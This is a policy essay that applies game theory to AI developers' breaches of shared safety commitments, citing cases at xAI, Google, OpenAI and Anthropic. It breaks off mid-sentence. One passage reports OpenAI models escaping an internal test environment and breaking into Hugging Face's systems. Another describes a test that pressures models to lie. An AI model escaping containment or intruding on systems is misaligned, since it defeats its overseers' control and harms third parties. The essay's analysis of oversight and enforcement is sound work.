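# What should happen after an AI developer breaks a shared safety norm

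## The safety promises AI developers share, and the game they create

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Since 2023 these companies and others have promised governments, the public and one another that they will test their models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks), publish what they find, and hold a model back when they lack the safeguards to release it safely. They made most of these promises voluntarily, and some now have the force of law. Sooner or later a developer will break one, by accident or by choice, and its rivals, its government and its customers will have to decide whether and how to respond. Their response, or lack of one, will also show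 every other developer what to expect if it breaks such a promise.

### What the developers have promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. The companies agreed to:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
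- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
- guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let whoever copies them run it;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- make AI-generated audio and images recognisable;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- study social harms such as bias;
- build AI for problems like early cancer detection.

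The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to keep all eight promises until regulation on the same matters came into force. Eight more firms, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key design flaw.

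The British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed, including several from outside the United States: Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 (Abu Dhabi) and Zhipu (China). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four more signatories the following February: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

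The Seoul signatories accepted a stopping rule, which the White House list lacks. Under AGORA's archived text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set a threshold at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, check how close its models come to it, and set out in advance what it will do on reaching it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they make the changes public and give reasons.

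A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued its first version that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, the developer names a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and applies stronger safeguards if it has. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently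 minimised the risk. At the higher threshold, "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Legislators then built on what the companies had written. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Some developers now keep two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet specific legal thresholds, while the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices the law doesn't require.

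### Why separately written policies make one norm

Twelve AI developers have each written their own safety policy, but the policies have enough in common to suggest shared rules, so a developer that breaks its own may also let down the others. METR found that all twelve include safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks, which are the same kind of document, against one list of 65 criteria. That would make little sense if the frameworks addressed different questions. Restaurants under a hygiene code similarly write their own plans for storing raw meat while all accepting the rule that they need one.

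The developers have a shared safety norm, meaning a rule of safe conduct that several of them have accepted, by joint pledge, through similar published policies or under law. They agree on the general steps (test, publish, hold back) but much less on exactly what counts as too risky. Nvidia and Cohere focus more on risks specific to particular uses than on catastrophe, and xAI and Magic rely on numerical test scores where most others use descriptions. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

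### A safeguard as a prisoner's dilemma

Safeguards take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that one monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company also reports that tighter security has delayed its research. A rival without these safeguards can spend the same resources on a better model. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem" because, if one developer paused to build protections while the rest pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now distinguishes between plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

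The standard game theory model for this kind of trap is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects who each gain by testifying against the other. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop a costly safeguard without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are payoffs, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
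| **A drops it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both developers keep the safeguard, both spend resources on it, but neither falls behind and the industry avoids accidents that would bring lawsuits and public anger on everyone. Each gets 3. If only one drops the safeguard, it gets 5 because it moves faster and still benefits from its rival's caution. Its rival gets 0 because it has spent resources on the safeguard, fallen behind, and remained exposed to whatever the other developer's model does. If both drop it, the race is as close as before but more dangerous, and each gets 1.

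Now consider A's choice. If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 5 by dropping and 3 by keeping. If B drops it, A gets 1 by dropping and 0 by keeping. Dropping pays better in both cases, so A need not even guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, and the two finish with 1 each when 3 each was on offer. (Taking turns at cheating would not rescue them. A pair that alternates collects 5 between them each round, against 6 for a pair that cooperates.)

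A promise affects this reasoning only if breaking it changes one of the numbers in the table. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". The table shows the logic behind that forecast and what a remedy has to change. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action among the leading developers and government measures that "shift incentives", which in the table means making the 5 smaller or the 3 larger.

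The real situation may not be quite this bad. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all expressed support for slowing or pausing frontier development under some conditions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that every such offer depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to go first. This behavior fits players who prefer 3 to 1 and fear ending up with 0, but it fits a milder game just as well. Suppose a developer thinks an unguarded model could cause a disaster it would be blamed for, so that dropping the safeguard alone is worth only 2. It would then want to keep the safeguard as long as its rival did, and would drop it only if it doubted the rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma is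 the harsher assumption, but it is safer to plan around because a penalty big enough to outweigh a temptation of 5 will also outweigh a temptation of 2.

### What repetition changes

Developers face this choice again with every model they train, so it can be modeled as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to what each did before. The table stays the same in every round, but A now has a reason to keep the safeguard, because B can respond in the next round to what A did in this one. B might copy A's last move (a strategy known as tit for tat), or cooperate until A's first breach and never again (grim trigger). Either way, A gains 2 points by dropping the safeguard today but may lose more than that in later rounds.

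Cooperation requires that the two developers value future rounds and don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would drop the safeguard in that round, because neither could respond in a later one. Knowing that, they would have no reason to keep the safeguard in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

The continuation weight, w, measures how much a party values the next round relative to the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At w = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 today, and the same payoff one round later counts as 2.43 (0.9 × 0.9 × 3). At w = 0.2, the two figures are 0.6 and 0.12, and threats about the future lose most of their effect. Impatience lowers w, and so does any doubt that there will be a next round. A developer near bankruptcy has a low w, as does one convinced that whoever builds the next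 model first will win for good, which some people in this industry believe.

The other complication is noise, the chance that a party errs or that others misread what it did. An engineer can misconfigure a monitoring system that the company intended to run. A company can also complete every test but describe them so badly that outsiders conclude it skipped some. From outside, both can be mistaken for defection, which means choosing to stop following the norm for one's own gain. Small error rates add up across rounds and developers. Suppose two developers always mean to keep the safeguard, and in each round each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to have dropped it. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. With twelve developers, it is about 46% in a single round. Any plan for responding to breaches therefore has to allow for apparent breaches that no developer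 intended.

### Where the model strains

Unlike the game in the table, the AI industry has more than two players, and they are not equal. The Future of Life Institute had seven reviewers grade nine companies on safety in 2026, and the overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and are not among the Seoul signatories. The payoffs also differ, because a developer with a long lead loses little by being the only one to keep a safeguard. The 0 in the table describes a company in a close race. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. The company commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

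Having more developers also undermines retaliation. If A responds to B's breach by dropping its own safeguard, the harm falls on B in a two-player game, but in a field of twelve it also falls on the ten other developers, most of whom did nothing wrong.

The table leaves out the public, which would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public loses nothing while both developers keep the safeguard, 10 if one drops it, and 20 if both do. A developer that punishes its rival by dropping the safeguard too doubles the public's loss. Dropping the safeguard is the only punishment available in the textbook game, and for AI it is close to the worst one.

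It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the search found no adequate document. Some of these companies largely do not develop models, and others may protect their weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do, and a rival deciding whether to retaliate would often have little more to go on.

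The basic logic still holds despite these strains, since a developer has a reason to keep a burdensome promise if breaking it would leave the developer worse off later. But the strains mean that a response to a breach has to target the right company, allow for error and leave everyone else's safeguards in place. The theory of cooperation and ordinary moral life offer several responses that can meet these requirements. An apology admits fault to those the breach affected. Restitution means making up for the harm the breach did, or giving up what the party in breach gained from it. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on that party because of the breach. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a breach without imposing the full penalty available, which differs from deciding that no breach took place.

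## What counts as a breach: mistake, disregard, disputed reading and rewritten rule

It makes sense to apologise for a breach, punish it or forgive it only after establishing that it happened. A breach is conduct that falls short of a norm the developer had accepted, whatever the developer's intention or motive.

Motive still affects what others should do next. Suppose a restaurant has promised in its hygiene plan to keep raw meat below 5°C. If the thermometer breaks and the meat sits at 9°C, that is a mistake. If the manager reads 9°C on a working thermometer and serves the meat anyway, that is disregard. If the food was fish and the owner says the plan covers only meat, the reading is disputed. If the owner changes the plan to allow 10°C, the rule has been rewritten. A sensible inspector would have the thermometer replaced, penalise the manager, rule on whether fish counts, and ask the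 owner for evidence that 10°C is safe. AI developers did all four in 2025 and 2026.

### Mistake: Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes this to a software flag, meant only for internal use, that had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

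Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026. It had used one of its models to search every message that people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. Even so, it changed its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

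These facts fit a mistake, since Anthropic had built the filters and gained nothing obvious by leaving them off for contractors. If so, it was a careless one. Nobody checked for eleven months that a safeguard against biological weapons was on, and Anthropic's February risk report left out the contractor platforms. Such carelessness calls for repairs, regular checks and a search for similar faults. A rival that treated it as defection and dropped its own filters in reply would be retaliating for something Anthropic had not chosen to do.

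### Disregard: xAI's limit and Google's missing reports

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework that allowed a model's release only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. Testers ask the model a question neutrally, ask again under pressure to lie, and count how often the model contradicts its own belief. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

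Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released anyway. xAI defended this by saying that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4, its main model, at tasks that could help an attacker. Earlier in the card, however, xAI said it ran these tests because people could use the model for general chat.

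*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, counters that the limit applied "full stop", whatever the model was for. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. The AI Lab Watch post also calls the limit nearly meaningless, because a model that lies when told to may have no hidden aims, and a model with hidden aims may pass the test. If so, the breach probably did little harm, but it was still a breach because xAI had made the limit a condition of release.

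xAI could have exempted coding models before the release. Instead it explained why the score did not matter and never mentioned the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly", although xAI had published both numbers itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, according to Gallagher, which put it just inside the limit.

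Google's case is less clear-cut. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and limitations. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrast the omission with promises Google had made at the White House, under a G7 code of conduct and in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week after that statement it had still not published one, though it did so later in April. The pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline. But a safety report is partly meant to help people decide whether and how to use a model, and a report published after release comes too late for those who have already started using it.

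In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong and users were on an unannounced model for seven days. But if Google did run the additional tests, it kept its promise to evaluate,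 and the remaining complaint is that it did not publish the results in time.

### Disputed reading: what OpenAI's framework requires

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging the systems that monitor it) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI concedes in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its internal monitoring would not have met the standard for these safeguards. It adds that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It says it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction.

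The disputed passage is a table with one column for risks and another for the safeguards OpenAI requires. The phrase about autonomy appears in the risk column, while the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment without any condition. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard need not apply where the risk beside it cannot arise. Its critics can reply that if OpenAI had wanted a condition, it would have put it in the safeguards column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary, lists the misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High rating and adds "probably", so at least one careful reader was in some doubt. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

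OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company admits it has no robust way to measure. It told Nolan that substitute tests and its own experts had found no such ability. It had been more cautious on cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, the safeguards might have been required even under its own reading. The Midas Project objected that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January.

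A second dispute began that July, after OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- it finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help;
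- it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but admitted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt (Nolan, 2026). That phrase limits only one of the two routes to Critical. The other depends on how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was, and the framework has no measure for either.

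OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and pointed to a review in progress. Its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had rated the model below Critical because, in tests, it could not complete autonomous attacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a different model, which the company used only internally. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its "first model to reach the Critical level", which implies that the company never gave the July models that rating. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did part of what a Critical rating would have required, without conceding that the July models deserved one.

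The Astra release brought a third complaint. In May 2026 OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, and committed to assessing each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and assigning a risk tier in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for Astra or for the two GPT-5.6 releases before it. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category, so an assessment under it would not supply the missing loss-of-control tier. Of OpenAI's three disputes, this one depends least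 on interpretation, because the main question is whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, and it could settle much of the matter by publishing them.

Vague promises produce such disputes even among readers with no stake in the answer. Wang and colleagues devised yes-or-no indicators for the White House commitments because the original text gave no way to decide whether a company had complied. Two team members then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), while two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The whole team discussed the rest and settled each score. The team names ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreements, along with uneven detail in the companies' documents.

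The wording also affects what the scores mean. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that don't make such products passed automatically. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta therefore received credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although a stricter reader could have failed it because encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

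### Rewritten rule: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its core pledge to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Gallagher reports the reasons two senior people gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

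Kaplan's reason is the prisoner's dilemma again. He does not want Anthropic to be the player that keeps the safeguard and gets 0. Karnofsky's reason is that a very strict rule can corrupt the measurements it relies on, because a company that would lose its business if a test came out positive has a motive to design tests that come out negative. The public might be safer with a milder rule that the company applies honestly.

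Gallagher answers that the old requirements were sound and failed because they bound Anthropic alone, so the remedy is to bind its competitors too. She also objects to Anthropic publishing a separate, much thinner document for legal compliance shortly before SB 53 took effect. That document set out risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. The pledge to pause stayed in the voluntary policy, where the law did not prevent Anthropic from removing it.

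Developers need to be able to correct their policies, and the Seoul pledge allows changes that a company announces and explains, as Anthropic did. But the pledge's stopping rule makes no exception for a company with reckless rivals. Anthropic can't release itself from the pledge by rewriting its own policy, because it made the pledge jointly with other companies and in front of governments.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only while no competitor is close behind. If it built a model whose risk it could not contain and went ahead because a rival was close, it would breach the Seoul pledge even if its own policy allowed this. In contract law, announcing in advance that one will not perform is called anticipatory repudiation, and the other side can respond at once. Anthropic has not gone that far, because it has only stopped promising to pause in some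 circumstances. But its rivals and governments have good reason to ask now what it would do, while the answer could still affect their own plans.

The timing of a rule change also matters, because a developer that changes a rule before it knows how much the rule will constrain it deserves more trust than one that changes it afterwards. If xAI had exempted coding models on 25 August, when it already had the 71.9% result, the change would have been hardly better than ignoring the limit, even though it would have been public and reasoned. OpenAI promised to clarify its framework in the same document that accompanied the disputed release. Anthropic's change is hard to judge by this test, because Karnofsky's account suggests that the company already felt constrained by its thresholds.

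### Can outsiders know what a developer intended?

Anthropic itself disclosed its missing filters, and xAI itself disclosed its high score, so disclosure alone doesn't show whether a breach was a mistake or disregard. A company's account of its motives is also weak evidence, because a company that broke a norm on purpose would call it a mistake too.

A developer's knowledge is easier to establish than its motive. xAI wrote both the limit and the score, and published them six days apart. Nobody outside the company can say whether it broke its rule out of commercial haste or because it sincerely believed the test was irrelevant, but it had the facts either way. For Deep Think, outsiders do not even know which model was running.

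A developer's record also helps. Suppose observers are 90% confident that a company sincerely means to keep a safeguard, and that a sincere company appears to break the rule in 5% of rounds and an insincere one in 50%. After one apparent breach, their confidence falls to about 47%, because a sincere company that appears to break the rule (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045) is slightly less likely than an insincere one that does (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). After a second in the next round, it falls to about 8%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one unexplained breach is poor grounds for a harsh penalty and two are much better grounds.

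The calculation works only if the breaches are independent. Anthropic's setting was wrong for eleven months, but this was one error and should count once. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations by OpenAI in September, and these appear to involve the same omission in successive releases, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI's intentions than three unrelated failures would be.

### Who should decide

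At present the developer usually decides whether it has broken its own rules. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI planned to take the July incident to the advisory group and the board committee. These people know more about the models than any outsider, but their company gains from releasing those models.

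Watchdogs such as the Midas Project and AI Lab Watch have no such conflict, though they do have a reason to look for violations. They mainly compare published documents with one another, so a developer can attract fewer accusations by publishing less. California's attorney general has legal authority that the watchdogs lack, but when Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the model was already on the market.

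Independent auditors could check a company's internal records, but Gallagher points out that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its thin compliance document. She prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an expert nonprofit that writes the standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would define the results it wants and license competing private bodies to develop the methods. The policy writer Dean Ball objects that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards, and Gallagher agrees that officials should not write the technical details.

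A smaller reform would settle many disputed readings without new technical standards. Courts often interpret an unclear term in an insurance policy against the company that drafted it. If an outside reviewer had applied the same principle to safety frameworks before each release, OpenAI would have had to install the misalignment safeguards or openly change its rule before it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex at scale. But developers would then have a reason to promise less. Anthropic's compliance document suggests that some already do so when a promise becomes legally binding, so the reform would also need to set a minimum for what every framework contains.

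## How one breach can lead others to stop cooperating

A developer that drops a safeguard puts the public at risk from its own models. If its rivals respond by dropping theirs, every model on the market becomes a risk. Whether they do depends on the strategy each follows, and the results of the best-known strategies can be worked out from the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers get 3 each if both keep the safeguard and 1 each if both drop it. If only one drops it, that developer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

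### Grim trigger

A developer playing grim trigger keeps the safeguard until its rival's first breach, then drops it for good. Suppose A and B both play this way. If A keeps the safeguard forever, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − w) today once A discounts each later round by the continuation weight w. If A drops it now, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the safeguard is at least as good when

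3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat. At w = 0.9, keeping the safeguard is worth 30 and dropping it is worth 14.

The threat does no harm unless someone makes a mistake. If each developer has a 5% chance per round of dropping the safeguard by accident, the first accident comes after about ten rounds on average, and both developers get 1 per round from then on. At w = 0.9, the risk of accidents cuts the value of the arrangement to each developer from 30 to about 20. If twelve developers each have the same 5% chance and all respond to any breach, the first accident comes after about two rounds on average.

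Accidents also make grim trigger a poor competitor. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) model a population of patient players who occasionally make mistakes, where strategies spread when they earn more than average. They look for strategies that can always fend off newcomers who make up no more than some fixed share of the population, whatever mix of strategies the newcomers use. Grim trigger and all other strategies that never forgive fail this test because they earn less after a mistake than forgiving ones do.

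The condition w ≥ 1/2 also assumes that A is certain B is playing grim trigger. Suppose instead that A thinks B is playing grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise drop the safeguard in every round. Comparing A's expected payoffs in the same way shows that A should start by keeping the safeguard only if p is at least (1 − w)/(3w − 1). At w = 0.9, A needs to be only 6% confident that B is playing grim trigger. At w = 0.6 it needs to be 50% confident, and at w = 0.5 it needs to be certain. Dal Bó and Pujals cite laboratory experiments in which players cooperated more often when grim trigger beat constant defection over a wider range of beliefs about the other player.

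One breach can therefore end cooperation even if nobody wants revenge. In the earlier example, one apparent breach cut observers' confidence in a company from 90% to about 47%. If A were willing to overlook the first breach and start again, 47% would be more than enough for A to cooperate at w = 0.9, but slightly too little at w = 0.6. The same breach could therefore end cooperation between impatient developers but not between patient ones.

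### Tit for tat after one mistake

Two developers who both play tit for tat, each copying the other's last move, can't recover from a single mistake, even though the strategy looks safer because it punishes each breach only once. In this example, A accidentally drops the safeguard in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | drops by mistake | keeps | 5 | 0 |
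| 3 | keeps | drops | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | drops | keeps | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | keeps | drops | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's good behaviour. They swap roles in round 4 and in every round after that. Each averages 2.5 a round, instead of the 3 it would have averaged without the mistake, and each can truthfully say it is only responding to the other.

A second mistake can make this better or worse. If the developer due to drop the safeguard keeps it by accident, both return to a payoff of 3. If the developer due to keep it drops it by accident, each keeps copying the other's drop, and both get 1 until another mistake restarts the alternation. With recurring mistakes in both directions, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the payoff table in the long run, so each developer averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Rarer mistakes make each phase last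 longer but don't change this average.

AI developers could average less than 2.25, because their mistakes usually involve dropping a safeguard, not keeping one. A company can leave a filter switched off by accident, as Anthropic did, but is unlikely to build and run one by accident. If mistakes only ever cause developers to drop safeguards, a pair that has both dropped them never returns to keeping them, and the long-run average falls to 1. At a 5% error rate, both have dropped them after about thirty rounds.

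### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Developers may not be able to avoid all this by punishing only real cheating. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which studies a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep prices high. The members can't see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats but also when demand is weak. If the members overlooked every low price, each of them could cheat and blame demand. So they agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, all of them will produce freely for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

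If price wars last long enough, cheating is unprofitable and no cartel member cheats. Weak demand then triggers every price war. The members know this, but they have to fight each war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards that rivals can't observe directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worrying sign, such as a missing test report, appears in 10% of rounds when both developers keep the safeguard and in 60% when one has dropped it. After each sign, both drop the safeguard for a few rounds as punishment. At w = 0.9, the punishment must last at least four rounds to deter cheating. The developers then spend about 29% of their time punishing each other for breaches that neither committed. If better inspection cut false alarms from 10% to 2%, three rounds would be enough. Because punishments would be both rarer and shorter,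 they would take up only about 6% of the developers' time.

AI developers can target their response to a breach more precisely than the firms in Green and Porter's cartel. Those firms can't tell from a low price which of them cheated, so they have to punish the whole cartel. Evidence about AI safeguards usually concerns a particular company, as xAI's published dishonesty score does, so other developers can respond to that company alone.

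### The last-round problem

All these threats work only on a developer that expects to be around for the punishment and to care about it. A developer that thinks its next model will win the race permanently has little to lose from later punishment. Suppose it would give the next round a weight of 0.9 if it were sure the contest would continue, but it sees a chance h that the contest will end first. Its continuation weight, w, is then 0.9 × (1 − h), which drops below 1/2 once h exceeds about 44%. Smaller values of h can matter too. At h = 1/3, w is 0.6, and the developer needs to be 50% confident that its rival will cooperate before cooperation is worth trying.

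The belief can undermine cooperation even if only one side holds it. If B thinks A expects to win soon, B will expect A to drop its safeguards and will have a reason to drop its own first.

The main reason to expect a decisive lead in AI is that models may start to build their own successors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this, which counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely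 to accelerate further.

Anthropic promises the most restraint when it has such a model and no competitor will have one soon. A leader in that position has the least to fear from its rivals' retaliation, so the repeated game gives it the weakest reason to behave well. The promise is therefore valuable if Anthropic keeps it, but rivals would have little power to enforce it. A leader would still have to deal with governments, courts and its own staff after winning the race, and if it cares about them, its w is higher than its lead over other developers would suggest.

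### Do matching clauses limit the damage?

Some developers have written down in advance how they may respond to a rival's lower standards. A matching clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival acts without comparable ones. OpenAI added one in April 2025, to be used if another frontier developer released a high-risk system with weaker protection. The company set itself four conditions. It would first:

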